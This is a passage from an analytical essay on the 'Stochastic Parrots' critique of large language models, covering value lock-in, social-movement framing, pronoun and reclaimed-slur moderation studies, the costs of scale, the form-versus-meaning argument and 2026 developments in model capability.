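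Frames also fail for reasons that have little to do with how often people hear them. Feminist frames did poorly in the Czech Republic in the 1990s because many women remembered paid work under communism as an exhausting duty that the state had imposed on them. Benford and Snow mention this as one of the few studied cases of a frame that failed. Three years earlier, Benford (1997) had called for more systematic empirical research on framing.

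Some experiences have no shared name for activists to use. In *Powerlessness and Social Interpretation*, the philosopher Miranda Fricker (2006) analysed a wrong she calls hermeneutical injustice. People suffer it when they cannot make an important experience understood, to themselves or others, largely because some group has had too little part in shaping the common vocabulary.

Fricker's main example is Carmita Wood, whose story Clanchy (2023) tells in *Transparency Politics and Its Limits*. Wood, a Black single mother of two, worked in a nuclear physics laboratory at Cornell University, where a professor repeatedly touched her. By 1974 the stress had given her chronic pain in her arm. She failed to get a transfer, quit, and applied for unemployment benefits. When an official asked why she had left, she could say only that her reasons were "personal". The New York Department of Labor turned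 her down, then rejected her appeal. In 1975 she went to a former colleague, Lin Farley, and Farley's feminist group. Every member had experienced something similar. They decided to hold a public meeting, needed a name for its subject, and chose "sexual harassment".

Fricker thinks Wood herself could not fully make sense of what was happening to her. Clanchy notes that this is hard to reconcile with Wood's decision to seek out a feminist group. But there is little dispute that the official failed to understand. In *Epistemic Injustice and the Preservation of Ignorance*, Fricker (2016) places such cases on a scale. At one end, nobody has the concept yet. Further along, a community has a well-developed vocabulary that outsiders do not share, as trans people long had with "cis".

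Better curation of training data can give a language model words that a community already uses, but not words that people have yet to invent. In 1974 no corpus could have supplied Wood with the term "sexual harassment", and a chatbot helping with her claim would probably have suggested something like "made to feel uncomfortable". A couple of years later feminists were using the term readily, and a developer who sought out their writing could have included it in a corpus.

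Maitra (2018) argues in *New Words for Old Wrongs* that labels such as "sexual harassment" help by presenting an experience as a new case of a familiar wrong, but also distort that experience. A movement may therefore want to replace its own term later, but by then models may have learned the old one thoroughly.

People who reclaim a slur change its meaning but not its spelling. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, distinguish reclaimed uses that express camaraderie within a group from those that express pride in belonging to it. They also describe how acceptance of three reclaimed words has differed in the United States. The b-word now appears in brand names, while the n-word remains taboo. Mainstream entertainment treated the f-word, a slur for gay men, as acceptable in the early 2000s, until campaigning and greater queer visibility led to a reassessment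 in the mid-2010s. A corpus with 20 years of web text would contain all of these uses, spelled identically.

### Black Lives Matter on Wikipedia

Bender and colleagues' main example was Wikipedia's coverage of Black Lives Matter. In *Black Lives Matter in Wikipedia*, Twyman, Keegan and Shaw (2016) started from the English Wikipedia's own lists of pages about the movement and selected 42 articles: one on Black Lives Matter itself, 37 on deaths of African Americans and four on protests. They collected 86,940 edits made by 6,795 editors from January 2009 to April 2016, covering these articles, their discussion pages and pages that redirect to them. They also counted daily page views for 2014 and 2015.

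For each death, they measured how long it took until somebody created an article.

| When the person died | Deaths with an article | Average time until the article appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2014 | 11 | 361 days |
| During 2014 | 10 | 107 days |
| After 2014 | 16 | 51 days |

Twyman and colleagues describe this as an 86 percent cut in Wikipedia's response time. But part of the drop comes from when their data end. An article about someone who died after 2014 could enter the data only if it appeared within 16 months. The articles on Rekia Boyd and Ramarley Graham, who both died in 2012, took 1,133 and 1,097 days to appear.

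Suppose editors always write up 80 percent of such deaths after 30 days and the rest after 1,000 days. The average delay for older deaths is 224 days. For deaths in the last 16 months it is only 30 days, because the slow articles do not exist yet, even though editors have not become any faster. In the real data, leaving out Boyd and Graham lowers the average for deaths before 2014 to about 193 days. That is still almost four times the latest figure, so editors may well have sped up, though probably by less than 86 percent.

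The long delays better support another of the study's findings, that new events sent people back to old ones. Boyd's article appeared in the same week as those on the death of Freddie Gray and the Baltimore protests that followed it in April 2015. When Gray died, views of the articles on Michael Brown and the unrest in Ferguson also jumped, nine months after those events. On average, about half of the editors of a newly created, less prominent article had also worked on one of the ten busiest.

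On the discussion page for the Black Lives Matter article, 74 editors argued about which deaths to include. One of the most active, MrX, asked whether Oscar Grant's death in 2009 had really inspired a movement that began four years later, or whether this was "some revisionist history on the part of the organization". He wanted clear documentation before the article linked the two. Connecting separate events is what Benford and Snow mean by building a frame, and Wikipedia's editors would not do it based only on the movement's own account.

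The study provides stronger evidence that coverage grew than that framing changed. Twyman and colleagues counted edits, delays and views, but did not analyse the wording of the articles, so they cannot show whether editors came to describe the deaths differently. They also had no comparison group of articles on unrelated subjects. Editing was concentrated in the articles on Michael Brown and Trayvon Martin, which, together with their discussion pages, accounted for 61 percent of all edits.

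None of the people in the study had a Wikipedia article until the media covered their death. This makes Bender and colleagues' caveat about the press more serious. If newspapers ignore a peaceful movement, Wikipedia's editors have no reliable sources for an article about it. If newspapers cover only the movement's violent moments, the editors have mainly reports of violence to cite.

### Newer pronouns as a test of new language

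A model could hinder a movement by sticking to old words because they vastly outnumber the new ones in its corpus. Pronouns allow a fairly clean test of this, because there is a right answer once a person has stated theirs. *MISGENDERED* (2023) tested models on "he", "she", singular "they", and newer pronouns such as "xe". The models read a sentence that declared someone's pronouns and had to fill in the missing pronoun in the next sentence.

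*Do They Understand Them?* (Tang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) reports that, without examples to follow, the models filled 75.9 percent of the gaps correctly for "he" and "she", 31.0 percent for "they" and 7.6 percent for the newer pronouns. The prompt had specified which word to use, but the models still got "they" and the newer pronouns wrong most of the time. *MISGENDERED* suggests that the newer pronouns were too rare in the pretraining corpora, and that the models had memorised links between names and pronouns.

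Those models are long obsolete. Tang and colleagues tested five more recent ones, including GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet, and found them notably better with "they" but still inconsistent with newer pronouns. They also reversed the task. For instance, they told the models that "Alex was very emotional" and that "xe cried loudly and often", then asked whether Alex was male, female or non-binary. In one example, the model relied on the name and answered "male". The test accepts only "non-binary" for such sentences, which is questionable because a pronoun does not determine a person's gender.

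A model that uses the right pronouns in a single sentence may still get them wrong in ordinary prose. *ProText* (2026), a test with long texts, reports high rates of misgendering even with "they". *GRUFF* (2026), which introduces a similar test for German, cites a 2026 result by Gautam that reasoning models barely beat chance when a text mentions several people.

The main counterargument is that models can learn a new word from a few examples. Tang and colleagues report that examples in the prompt raised the older models' accuracy on newer pronouns to between 45 and 65 percent, but elsewhere in the paper they write that examples brought little improvement. *MISGENDERED* itself calls the adaptation moderate. Putting two examples in the prompt also lowered accuracy on "they" from 94.2 to 69.2 percent in one model and from 92.5 to 66.1 percent in another, while raising it from 33.4 to 50.9 percent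 in a third.

This kind of learning lasts only while the examples stay in the prompt. A campaign can put its vocabulary into its own prompts, and a company can add it to a chatbot's standing instructions. But the campaign wants to change the job advertisements of employers who have never heard of it, and those employers will do neither.

### Filters that treat reclaimed slurs as abuse

A filter can hinder a movement more directly, by removing what its members write. The word list used to filter the C4 corpus removed such writing from training data, and automated moderation removes it from social media. *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias* (Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues, 2024) mentions that a toxicity filter used on *New York Times* comments scored tweets by contestants in a drag show as more toxic than tweets by white nationalists.

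For their own test, they took tweets by people with non-binary pronouns in their profiles and turned them into 109 templates, into which they inserted eight different slurs. Six gender-queer annotators judged whether each post would be harmful if its author belonged to the group that the slur targets. Five language models then rated the same posts. The researchers scored them with

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

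where TP is the number of harmful posts a model flags, FP the number of harmless posts it flags and FN the number of harmful posts it misses. If 10 of 100 posts are harmful and a model flags 80, including all 10, its F1 is 0.22. Where the text itself suggested that the author belonged to the group, no model scored above 0.24. These clues should have made the posts easier to judge. However, the researchers had deliberately started from tweets that an existing filter rated as highly toxic, so the result describes hard cases and not reclaimed language in general.

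Platforms are now replacing such filters with language models that receive a moderation policy in plain words, partly because Perspective API, a widely used toxicity filter, is closing. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested four models built for moderation and four general-purpose ones, all from about 2024, on 300 posts containing the n-word, f-word or b-word. Members of the affected communities had labelled each post. To compare a model with the majority of these annotators, they used Cohen's kappa:

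κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of posts on which the two agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. About 59 percent of the posts were reclaimed uses. If a model also called 59 percent of them reclaimed, the two would agree on 52 percent by chance. Agreement on 66 percent would then give a kappa of 0.30. That was the best overall result in the study, and the worst was −0.10. Nearly every model did worse than chance on the n-word, and the models did best on the b-word, which people of all backgrounds now use.

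WildGuard, a moderation model from the Allen Institute for AI, flagged every reclaimed post as harmful. It was designed mainly to check people's exchanges with chatbots, so the test was partly unfair, but a platform could easily use it on posts too. Meta's LlamaGuard 3 provides stronger evidence because its written policy prohibits content that "demeans or dehumanizes people", which a reclaimed slur does not do. Yet it put reclaimed and derogatory posts into much the same hate category. A model can therefore misclassify a movement's language even when the policy it applies allows that language.

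When Chance and Chang added a sentence to the policy for Google's ShieldGemma saying that reclaimed language is not a violation, the model's F1 for finding reclaimed posts rose from 0.45 to 0.64. Its average estimate that a post breaks the rules fell by 0.13 for reclaimed posts and 0.06 for derogatory ones, so it separated the two a little better on average, although Chance and Chang attribute the improvement to a uniform fall. The lower estimates also made the model more likely to let real abuse through. Explicit definitions improved three other models and made two worse. LlamaGuard 3 and WildGuard could not take such instructions at all.

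Disagreement within the communities themselves partly explains the models' low agreement with the labels. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the 21 annotators who supplied the labels in the study by Chance and colleagues reached 0.21 for the b-word, 0.15 for the f-word and 0.06 for the n-word. The study recruited them all from networks for Black people, queer people and women in AI research, and a wider sample might disagree even more. No model can closely match the majority's judgements when that majority is often narrow, but this does not justify a filter that flags everything. The older Perspective API also erred in a consistent direction. For the n-word and f-word, its scores fitted the annotators' judgements better when the annotators imagined that an outsider had written the post.

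Filters might recognize reclaimed slurs better if they took the writer's identity into account. In *AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE*, Tedeschini and Fasulo (2026) trained a model to estimate from a text whether its author belongs to the LGBTQ+ community, and used that estimate to detect reclaimed slurs in Italian and Spanish. The results were not significantly better than a simpler model's. Such a filter would also have to estimate people's sexuality, which many have good reason to keep private.

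Opponents of a movement can get past filters by choosing milder words. Benford and Snow cite research on white separatists who presented their cause in terms of "love", "pride" and "heritage preservation". Software that reacts mainly to slurs would allow posts worded this way and remove posts in which people use a slur they have reclaimed.

### Writing assistants and the readers of Wikipedia

Writing assistants could replace a movement's wording with more common wording. This is plausible because, in the autocomplete experiments, suggestions removed cultural detail from Indian writers' essays and shifted people's opinions on public issues. But the experiments did not test whether an assistant replaces a contested term with an older one.

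In their work on reclaimed slurs, Chance and Chang asked models to explain their decisions. Without definitions in the prompt, the models explained reclaimed uses of the b-word with terms such as "affectionately" and "playful", and those of the f-word with "LGBTQ" and "relationships". Given a general definition of reclaimed language, they wrote about "identity", "camaraderie" and "pride" for all three slurs studied. The definition was meant to make models more respectful, but it removed differences between the communities from their explanations. An assistant following a well-meant style guide could remove such differences from a movement's leaflets.

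Chatbots could also draw readers away from Wikipedia, where editors argue about how events fit together. Twyman and colleagues found that reading and editing rose and fell together. Daily views of the article on Freddie Gray correlated at 0.94 with edits to the article on the Baltimore protests. The news probably drove both, so this does not prove that fewer readers would lead to fewer edits.

In their data, nearly half of the editors (3,275 of 6,795) had no account, and these editors made only 9 percent of the edits. Many had presumably come to read and then changed something. If such visitors disappeared, most of the work on these articles would still get done at first. Over time, though, Wikipedia might recruit fewer regular editors, since some of them begin as casual visitors. Readers would also lose the habit of going from an article about one death to articles about earlier ones, unless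 the chatbot mentioned the earlier cases.

### Routes around the models

Movements rely on more than text that a model might filter or rewrite. Wood's group found its term by talking in person. Twyman and colleagues note that images, videos and hashtags on Twitter and other social media were pivotal in the rise of Black Lives Matter; Wikipedia coverage came later. Activists can also use chatbots themselves, for example to translate a leaflet for a community the movement has not reached, and the models will probably keep the movement's terms.

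None of these studies measured whether a language model affected any movement's success. The studies of pronouns and slurs tested models on prepared sentences and posts, and Twyman and colleagues finished collecting data years before chatbots became common. The claim that models hold movements back is therefore still a forecast, although the errors that could cause this are well documented.

The closure of Perspective API gives researchers a chance to test part of this. If platforms switch to different replacements at different times, researchers could compare how many posts with reclaimed words stay up, and how many people see them, before and after each switch. They could also check whether the reclaimed meaning spreads more slowly where the new filter removes more of these posts.

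Even if models clearly changed a movement's language, it would still be uncertain how much that mattered to the movement's success. Benford and Snow cite a study of the US civil rights movement, which settled on a frame of equal rights after internal battles over framing. The outcome depended less on which frame appealed most to the public than on who controlled the funding, whom politicians favoured and which organisations the authorities repressed.

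## The argument against relying on ever larger models

Value lock-in was one warning in a paper mostly about size. Bender and colleagues asked whether language models could be too big, and they counted both the number of parameters and the amount of training text as size. Their case against ever larger models has four premises:

1. The costs fall mostly on people who gain little from the models.
2. The expense keeps most researchers from taking part.
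3. Models trained on text alone do not understand language, so rising test scores give a false picture of progress.
4. Work on larger models takes time and money away from better research.

A reader can accept some of these claims and reject others. The two about money could be true even if large models understood everything. The claim about lost research depends heavily on the one about understanding, because work on scale is a poor investment only if it fails or if a cheaper approach would achieve the same result.

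### Costs and who bears them

Bender and colleagues cited a 2018 analysis by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI, which found that the computation used in the largest training runs had increased 300,000-fold in six years, doubling about every four months. Under Moore's law, by which the number of transistors on a chip doubles roughly every two years, the increase would have been eightfold.

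They also cited an estimate by Strubell and others that raising an English-to-German translation score by 0.1 point cost about $150,000 in computation. The score, BLEU, runs from 0 to 100 and measures how many word sequences a machine translation shares with a human one. But the money went to neural architecture search, in which software tests many model designs, so the figure is weak evidence about the cost of making models larger.

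Strubell and others put the emissions from one such search at 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, as much as an average person causes in 57 years. In *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (2021), David Patterson, Jeff Dean and colleagues, most of them at Google, calculated that this was about 88 times what the search had actually emitted. Dean's complaint that the draft neglected work on efficiency therefore had some substance. But Patterson and his colleagues also estimated that training a single large model, GPT-3, had emitted 552 tonnes, almost twice the 284 tonnes in the draft paper's most alarming example.

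Bender and colleagues' main concern was whether it was fair for people in the Maldives, or the 800,000 people hit by floods in Sudan in 2020, to bear the environmental harm from English models when nobody was building similar ones for Dhivehi or Sudanese Arabic. One training run has no measurable effect on a flood, so the argument has to be about the combined effect of many. The International Energy Agency estimated in *Energy and AI* (2025) that data centres, including their uses other than AI, consumed about 1.5 percent of the world's electricity in 2024, and that their consumption would more than double by 2030.

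Spending has grown more than the 2021 figures suggested. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2023 that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million to train. In November 2026 Anthropic disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, as Fortune reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Anthropic's revenue that quarter was $17 billion, so the commitments equal about 13 years of sales at that rate.

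One harm not foreseen in the 2021 paper affects poor people much more directly than carbon dioxide does. AI data centres have made memory chips scarce, and the market researcher IDC expects the average price of a smartphone to rise by about 29 percent in 2026. It forecasts sales of about 180 million phones under $200 in 2027, down from 533 million in 2025, according to Android Authority's *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027*. For many people, a cheap phone is the only way to get online. If fewer of them can buy one, fewer will write text that crawlers can find, which would also make future training corpora less balanced.

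Costs also fall on the neighbours of data centres. *An AI Critic Talks to a Tech School* (Horgan, 2026) mentions higher electricity prices and lower home values among the reasons why US politicians of both parties now oppose new data centres. The other half of the premise, that the people who pay gain little, is weaker than it was, because more than a billion people use AI and developers can draw on far more non-English text than they used for GPT-3. But wider benefits do not make the distribution fair, since people who can no longer afford a phone miss out on them.

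### Who can still do the research

Few universities could pay to train GPT-3 in 2020, and none could now pay to train a leading model. Bender and colleagues feared that the cost of large models would limit who contributes to the field and which languages get good technology.

This has come true for training the strongest models. It is less true of research in general, because some companies release their models' parameters for anyone to use. The best of these open models are only some months behind the leading ones. Much of what outsiders know about values in language models comes from work on these open models, including the experiments by Liu and colleagues that shifted Llama between Democratic and Republican answers. Outsiders can also afford to train small models from scratch, such as GPT-1914.

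Outsiders would need to vary the pretraining of a large model to find out whether a group's share of the corpus or the total amount of its text determines how a leading model frames issues. Most cannot do this, so the cost of scale has made the lock-in argument harder to test.

### Form, meaning and the octopus

The claim that language models do not understand comes from *Climbing towards NLU*, which Bender wrote with the computational linguist Alexander Koller in 2020. (NLU stands for natural language understanding.) Bender (2023), in *ChatGP-why*, a lecture on uses of synthetic text, goes through its definitions. Form is anything a person can observe of language, such as marks on a page or movements of the mouth. Meaning is the relationship between a form and something outside language:

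M ⊆ E × I

Here *E* is the set of expressions, *I* is the set of communicative intents, and *M* contains the pairs of expressions and intents that belong together. Understanding means recovering the intent *i* from an expression *e* in its context. An expression also has a standing meaning, which stays the same across conversations. If someone deciding whether to take an umbrella asks if it is raining, the standing meaning of "yes" is about the weather, but the intent may well be about the umbrella.

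Bender and Koller argue that nobody can learn these pairs from the expressions alone. In their thought experiment, A and B live on separate islands and exchange text messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable and learns the patterns in the messages, but never sees anything they are about. Then O takes B's place. O can get by with a remark about lava lamps when A mentions a pretty sunset, and with a few words of praise when A describes a homemade coconut catapult. But when a bear attacks A, who has only a stick and asks for advice, O can't give any that is useful. Bender illustrated this with answers from GPT-2, including "You're not going to get away with this!"

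A later version replaces the octopus with a person in the National Library of Thailand who does not know Thai. The person has unlimited time and food, but the library has no pictures and no words in any other language. Bender argues that the person could learn Thai there only by using outside knowledge, such as by finding a Thai translation of a book they already know well.

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* takes its title from this argument. It describes a language model as stitching together forms from its training text according to probabilities, "without any reference to meaning". "Stochastic" means random according to a probability distribution, so the metaphor allows for sentences that nobody has written before. In a 2024 interview published in *Unsafe AI for Education*, Bender, Costello and colleagues (2025) recall that in 2020 people used language models mainly as parts of larger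 systems, for instance to choose between possible transcriptions of a recording. The *Stochastic Parrots* team therefore thought it was taking a risk by writing about people reading generated text.

Evidence at the time supported the claim. Researchers had found that BERT did well on some tests by using accidental cues in the questions. In tests of whether one sentence follows from another, for example, it relied on how many words the two shared. A model that does this will wrongly label "the lawyer thanked the judge" as following from "the judge thanked the lawyer". When researchers removed such cues, the scores fell. Bender and colleagues asked whether the field had learned anything from these scores about building machines that understand, or had gone "down the garden path".

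The octopus story combines a prediction with a definition, and the prediction has held up much worse. The prediction is that a learner with access only to form will fail when something new happens. But a current chatbot would give A sensible advice about the bear, because it has learned from an enormous number of texts about bears, sticks and emergencies, whereas O had only the messages of two people. Developers now also train models on images and on whether the programs the models write run correctly. What a program does when it runs is outside its text, so by Bender's definition these models get at least some access to meaning.

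The definition is harder to refute because no performance could count against it. If understanding requires having learned from the world, a model that learned only from text does not understand, however good its answers are. But then the claim gives no reason to expect bad answers and cannot support the view that high test scores are an illusion.

Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, tested the strong claim that surface patterns, such as which words tend to occur together, can explain everything models write. They described fictional languages with rare or unheard-of features and asked models to follow the rules without examples of correct output. Following familiar patterns would often have given the wrong answer. They used GPT-4o, the Chinese model Qwen with and without written-out reasoning, the open model OLMo and a version of Llama that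 had only been pretrained, and collected 50 answers for each model and rule.

For every rule, at least one model clearly followed the instructions, and some translations matched the answer key exactly. Even the pretrained Llama moved in the right direction, though less strongly. Zimmerman and colleagues regard this as proof that abstraction based on meaning exists in models, but they do not claim that models have human-like understanding. They also found that familiar wording still strongly influenced the output. This may matter more for value lock-in than the main result, since a model can capture a new term's meaning and still revert to the common term.

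Other critics reject the distinction between form and meaning as a test. *Language Models Model Language* (2025) objects that it comes from particular theories of language that linguists can reasonably dispute. *Large language models have learned to use language* (2025) considers it unscientific to judge models by how well they fit one theory. These replies have some merit, but they do not address responsibility. Bender and colleagues also warned that nobody is responsible for a generated text in the way that a writer is responsible for a letter, and this remains true however good the text is.

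### What models had done by late 2026

On November 23, 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP. The problem had been open since the late 1970s and concerns two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers. For a table with *a* and *b* in the top row and *c* and *d* in the bottom row, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. The determinant is quick to compute even for large tables, but the proofs show that the number of additions and multiplications needed for the permanent grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the table.

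The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson reported the proofs in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). In *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), Lance Fortnow, another complexity theorist, called the theorem "the most important computational complexity result of the year" so far. Both proofs have versions for Lean, a program that checks every logical step. The explanation that worked for BERT cannot apply here, because nobody had an answer that a model could have copied and there were no multiple-choice options with accidental cues.

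In the 2024 interview, Bender said that a model's output is true or useful only by chance. A proof is a long series of steps that all have to be right, so chance is not a credible explanation for a model's proof that Lean has verified.

Progress on ordinary paid work has been nearly as fast. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in 2025, measures how often AI agents' work on real freelance projects is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5 percent. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21 percent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

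When people ask Bender how it feels to see the 2021 paper's predictions come true, she replies that they were warnings, not predictions. She also names things the paper missed, including how enthusiastic people would be about generated text. Still, the paper's advice to put less effort into scale rested partly on a wrong forecast of what larger models would be able to do, namely that they would go on imitating competence without acquiring it.

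The proofs do not affect most of the other warnings. A model that can prove a theorem may still describe immigrants in outdated terms, and training it still uses electricity. The results even meet one of the conditions Bender set out in 2023 for using generated text, that people should be able to check the content thoroughly and efficiently. Lean makes this possible for proofs, but no comparable tool exists for the tone of a job advertisement or the framing of a news summary, and value lock-in would work through texts like these.

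### How much of the progress came from size

The word "scale" can refer to a model's parameters, its training text or the computation spent on it. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and others at OpenAI found that prediction improves smoothly as all three grow. They measured loss, the average of −ln P for each token, where P is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. With the best use of computation *C*, loss follows roughly

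L(C) = (C₀ / C)^0.05

where C₀ is a constant. Ten times as much computation therefore lowers the loss by about 11 percent, and 300,000 times as much lowers it by about 47 percent. Each improvement costs far more than the one before. In *Hype, Sustainability, and the Price of the Bigger-is-Better Paradigm in AI* (2025), Gaël Varoquaux, Sasha Luccioni and Meredith Whittaker object to scaling partly on this ground, that the demand for computation grows faster than performance does.

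They also dispute that better performance comes from greater scale and that every interesting problem needs a large model. The 2026 results count against them on the hardest problems, where the leading companies' most expensive systems are well ahead. Their case is better on everyday tasks. Anthropic itself recommends Claude Opus 5.5 for most coding and knowledge work, although Fable 5.2 scored about twice as high on the Remote Labor Index.

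Nobody outside the companies can say how much recent progress came from more parameters and more text, because the companies do not publish parameter counts or amounts of training text for their leading models. But much of it certainly came from other changes. Developers now use a lot of computation for reinforcement learning, a kind of post-training in which a model tries a task many times and the software strengthens whatever led to success. Models also use more computation on each answer. Anthropic measured Fable's 41.3 percent at a high "effort" setting, which lets the model use more. A model that has only been pretrained can also do surprisingly little, as Liu and colleagues found when they tested small models on multiple-choice questions.

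The sceptics of 2021 were partly right that enlarging the model and its corpus would not be enough. But the missing part was further training of a very large pretrained model of the same kind, not the switch to smaller, carefully documented datasets that Bender and colleagues recommended.

No one can know whether the field would have done better with other methods. About 26 percent of the papers that Bender and colleagues sampled from three leading conferences since 2018 cited BERT, which shows how much attention one approach had drawn within about two years. Their complaint that this left researchers less time for technology in small languages has held up better than their doubts about where the approach would lead. Progress in mathematics, such as a proof that VP ≠ VNP, does not give Dhivehi speakers automatic captions.

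A falling loss can also hide harm to particular groups. In *Scaling Laws Do Not Scale* (2023), Fernando Diaz and Michael Madaio argue that larger datasets include more communities, whose members may disagree about what a good output is, while scaling laws track one measure for everyone. Suppose a community writes 1 percent of the text used to test a model. A new version lowers the loss on everyone else's text from 2.00 to 1.90 but raises it on the community's text from 3.00 to 3.20. The overall loss still falls, from 2.01 to 1.91.

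The argument is mainly conceptual and draws on earlier work in social science and machine learning. It shows that an average loss can mislead, but not how often this happens. A developer can address the invented case by reporting the loss for each community separately. Disagreement about what counts as good is harder to handle, because members of a community may not want the model that predicts their words best. For example, someone who has just persuaded an employer to stop using a demeaning phrase would prefer a model that predicts that phrase badly.

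### Whether the dangers come from size

Apart from his complaint about politics, Goldberg objected that none of the paper's concerns is about size. Small models can also be trained on bad text and repeat it, and they can be just as hard to interpret. Size is not a reliable guide to energy use either. Google's Switch-C had 1.57 trillion parameters, nine times as many as GPT-3, yet it was more efficient than some smaller models in the paper's list. Other designs reuse the same parameters in many layers, which reduces the parameter count but not the computation. Goldberg worried that a debate about size would lead people to think small models were safe.

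Gebru replied on social media that the paper counted the size of the training data as part of a model's size, which its first paragraph after the abstract confirms. Goldberg answered that even on this reading the paper shows only that a large dataset is not *enough* to ensure diversity or quality, and that it gives no reason why a dataset could be *too* large.

Bender and colleagues recommend that developers collect only as much text as they can document within their budget. Collecting more creates what they call documentation debt, where the data is undocumented and too large to document afterwards. On this view, a dataset is too big when its makers can no longer describe it, so the size limit depends on their budget and the quality of their tools. Developers can now have a model label billions of pages, as they did to make FineWeb-Edu, which raises the limit but makes them rely on another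 model for the description.

Goldberg also overlooked a danger of increasing the number of parameters. Bender and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers got language models to reproduce personal information from their training text, and larger models were more susceptible than smaller ones.

A reader called DeNeutoy added, in a comment beneath the essay, that larger models are harder to interpret. Even a linear model, the simplest kind, would be extremely difficult to understand with a billion parameters. If a model with 100 parameters wrote as well as GPT-3, specialists could work out how it functioned, if necessary by trying every possibility. Large models also need several expensive processors just to run, which discourages people from studying their biases. Goldberg's rule that size is irrelevant therefore goes too far, but he was right about most of the harms in the paper,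 including stereotypes and abusive text.

The linguist Philip Resnik went further and argued in 2024 that harmful bias is inherent in the design of large language models. Language Log's *Stochastic parrots extended* quotes his main example, three statistically true generalisations about nurses: they work in healthcare, tend to wear blue on the job, and tend to wear a dress to a smart party.

The statement about healthcare is true because of what "nurse" means. The other two only happen to be true at present. Using blue clothing as a clue to somebody's job is harmless, but many people would object to a guest who assumed that a woman in a dress was a nurse. Resnik argues that a model learns all three in the same way, from how often words occur together, and so has no basis for treating them differently.

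A commenter on the blog asked how it could be wrong to rely on a true statistic. Resnik replied with the example of a bank. The bank could estimate the probability that someone will default from the person's group *G* alone, P(default | G). If it also knows other things about the person, *A*, *B* and *C*, it could use P(default | G, A, B, C). Relying on the group alone treats it as the only thing about the person that matters.

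Suppose, using invented numbers, that people with a steady repayment record default 2 percent of the time and everyone else 12 percent, whatever their group. If 40 percent of one group and 80 percent of another have a steady record, the groups' overall default rates are 8 and 4 percent. A bank that judges applicants only by their group will treat an applicant with a steady record from the first group as an 8 percent risk, four times the true figure.

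This supports Resnik's moral point, but it also suggests how larger models could do better. A model that can take more of an applicant's circumstances into account can rely less on generalisations about the applicant's group. Text also probably contains some basis for telling the three statements apart, because people often write about why one should not assume that a woman is a nurse, and models learn from those sentences too. Developers can reinforce this in post-training. Resnik's argument is stronger if the claim is that word frequencies alone do not settle which generalisations are acceptable. People have to decide that, and a decision made in 2024 can become outdated.

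### Which links of the lock-in argument need scale

Most of the lock-in argument also applies to small models. A small corpus overrepresents dominant views if a developer collects it from the same websites with the same filters, and it goes out of date just as fast. The difference with a large corpus is that developers can't select the text by hand. Nobody can read 15 trillion tokens, so they have to leave the choice to a crawler and a classifier.

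Retraining most clearly depends on scale, since its cost rises with both the number of parameters and the amount of training text. But the leading companies have become rich enough to pay for frequent new versions.

A model of any size can carry outdated values. Several of the filters that mistook reclaimed slurs for abuse, such as WildGuard and LlamaGuard 3, are small by current standards. Platforms prefer small models for this work because they have to check every post cheaply. If developers gave up large models, these filters would still harm movements that have reclaimed a word.

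Scale matters much more to whether people take up a model's values. Few people would have asked GPT-2 for help with a letter, and a model that nobody uses cannot influence anyone. Large models became useful enough for a billion people to consult, and so expensive that only a few companies can make them, so each company's choices have more influence. The danger that Bender and colleagues attributed to size may therefore come mainly from the models' success, which they did not expect.

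### Proposals to slow down

In November 2026 two of the leading companies proposed to slow down or limit their own progress, though not for the reasons given in 2021. Amodei, who now runs Anthropic and whose 2018 figures Bender and colleagues had cited, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two to three days.

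On the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The suggested measure is perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones.

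Kaplan, now at Anthropic, answered in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He added that limiting perplexity would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. Kaplan was first author on the scaling laws paper, so his view is good evidence that much recent progress no longer appears in the measure those laws describe.

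Bender and Gebru are unlikely to see these proposals as agreement with them. Horgan reports that Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna regard talk of AI catastrophe as another form of hype, because it too implies that the systems have extraordinary powers. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Bender (2026) denies that the term "AI" refers to a coherent set of technologies and argues that researchers mistook the sheer size of datasets for a sign of generality. In *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of “AI”*, Bender (2026) repeats that a language model's only input is form and urges scholars to refuse AI in their teaching and research.

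In 2021, the paper asked researchers to weigh costs, document their data and consider whether they needed larger models. Bender (2026) took a harder line in an August 2026 post, which recommended leaving an "untenable, uncomfortable middle ground" for "firm 'AI' resistance". At the talk that Horgan attended, she took hope from local opposition to data centres. *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)* (Duran, 2026) reports that Gebru also attacks the environmental toll of data centres and considers them not really necessary. Their objections to data centres do not depend on whether models understand anything. The advice to refuse AI in research is harder to defend now that AI has settled problems that people had failed to solve for decades.

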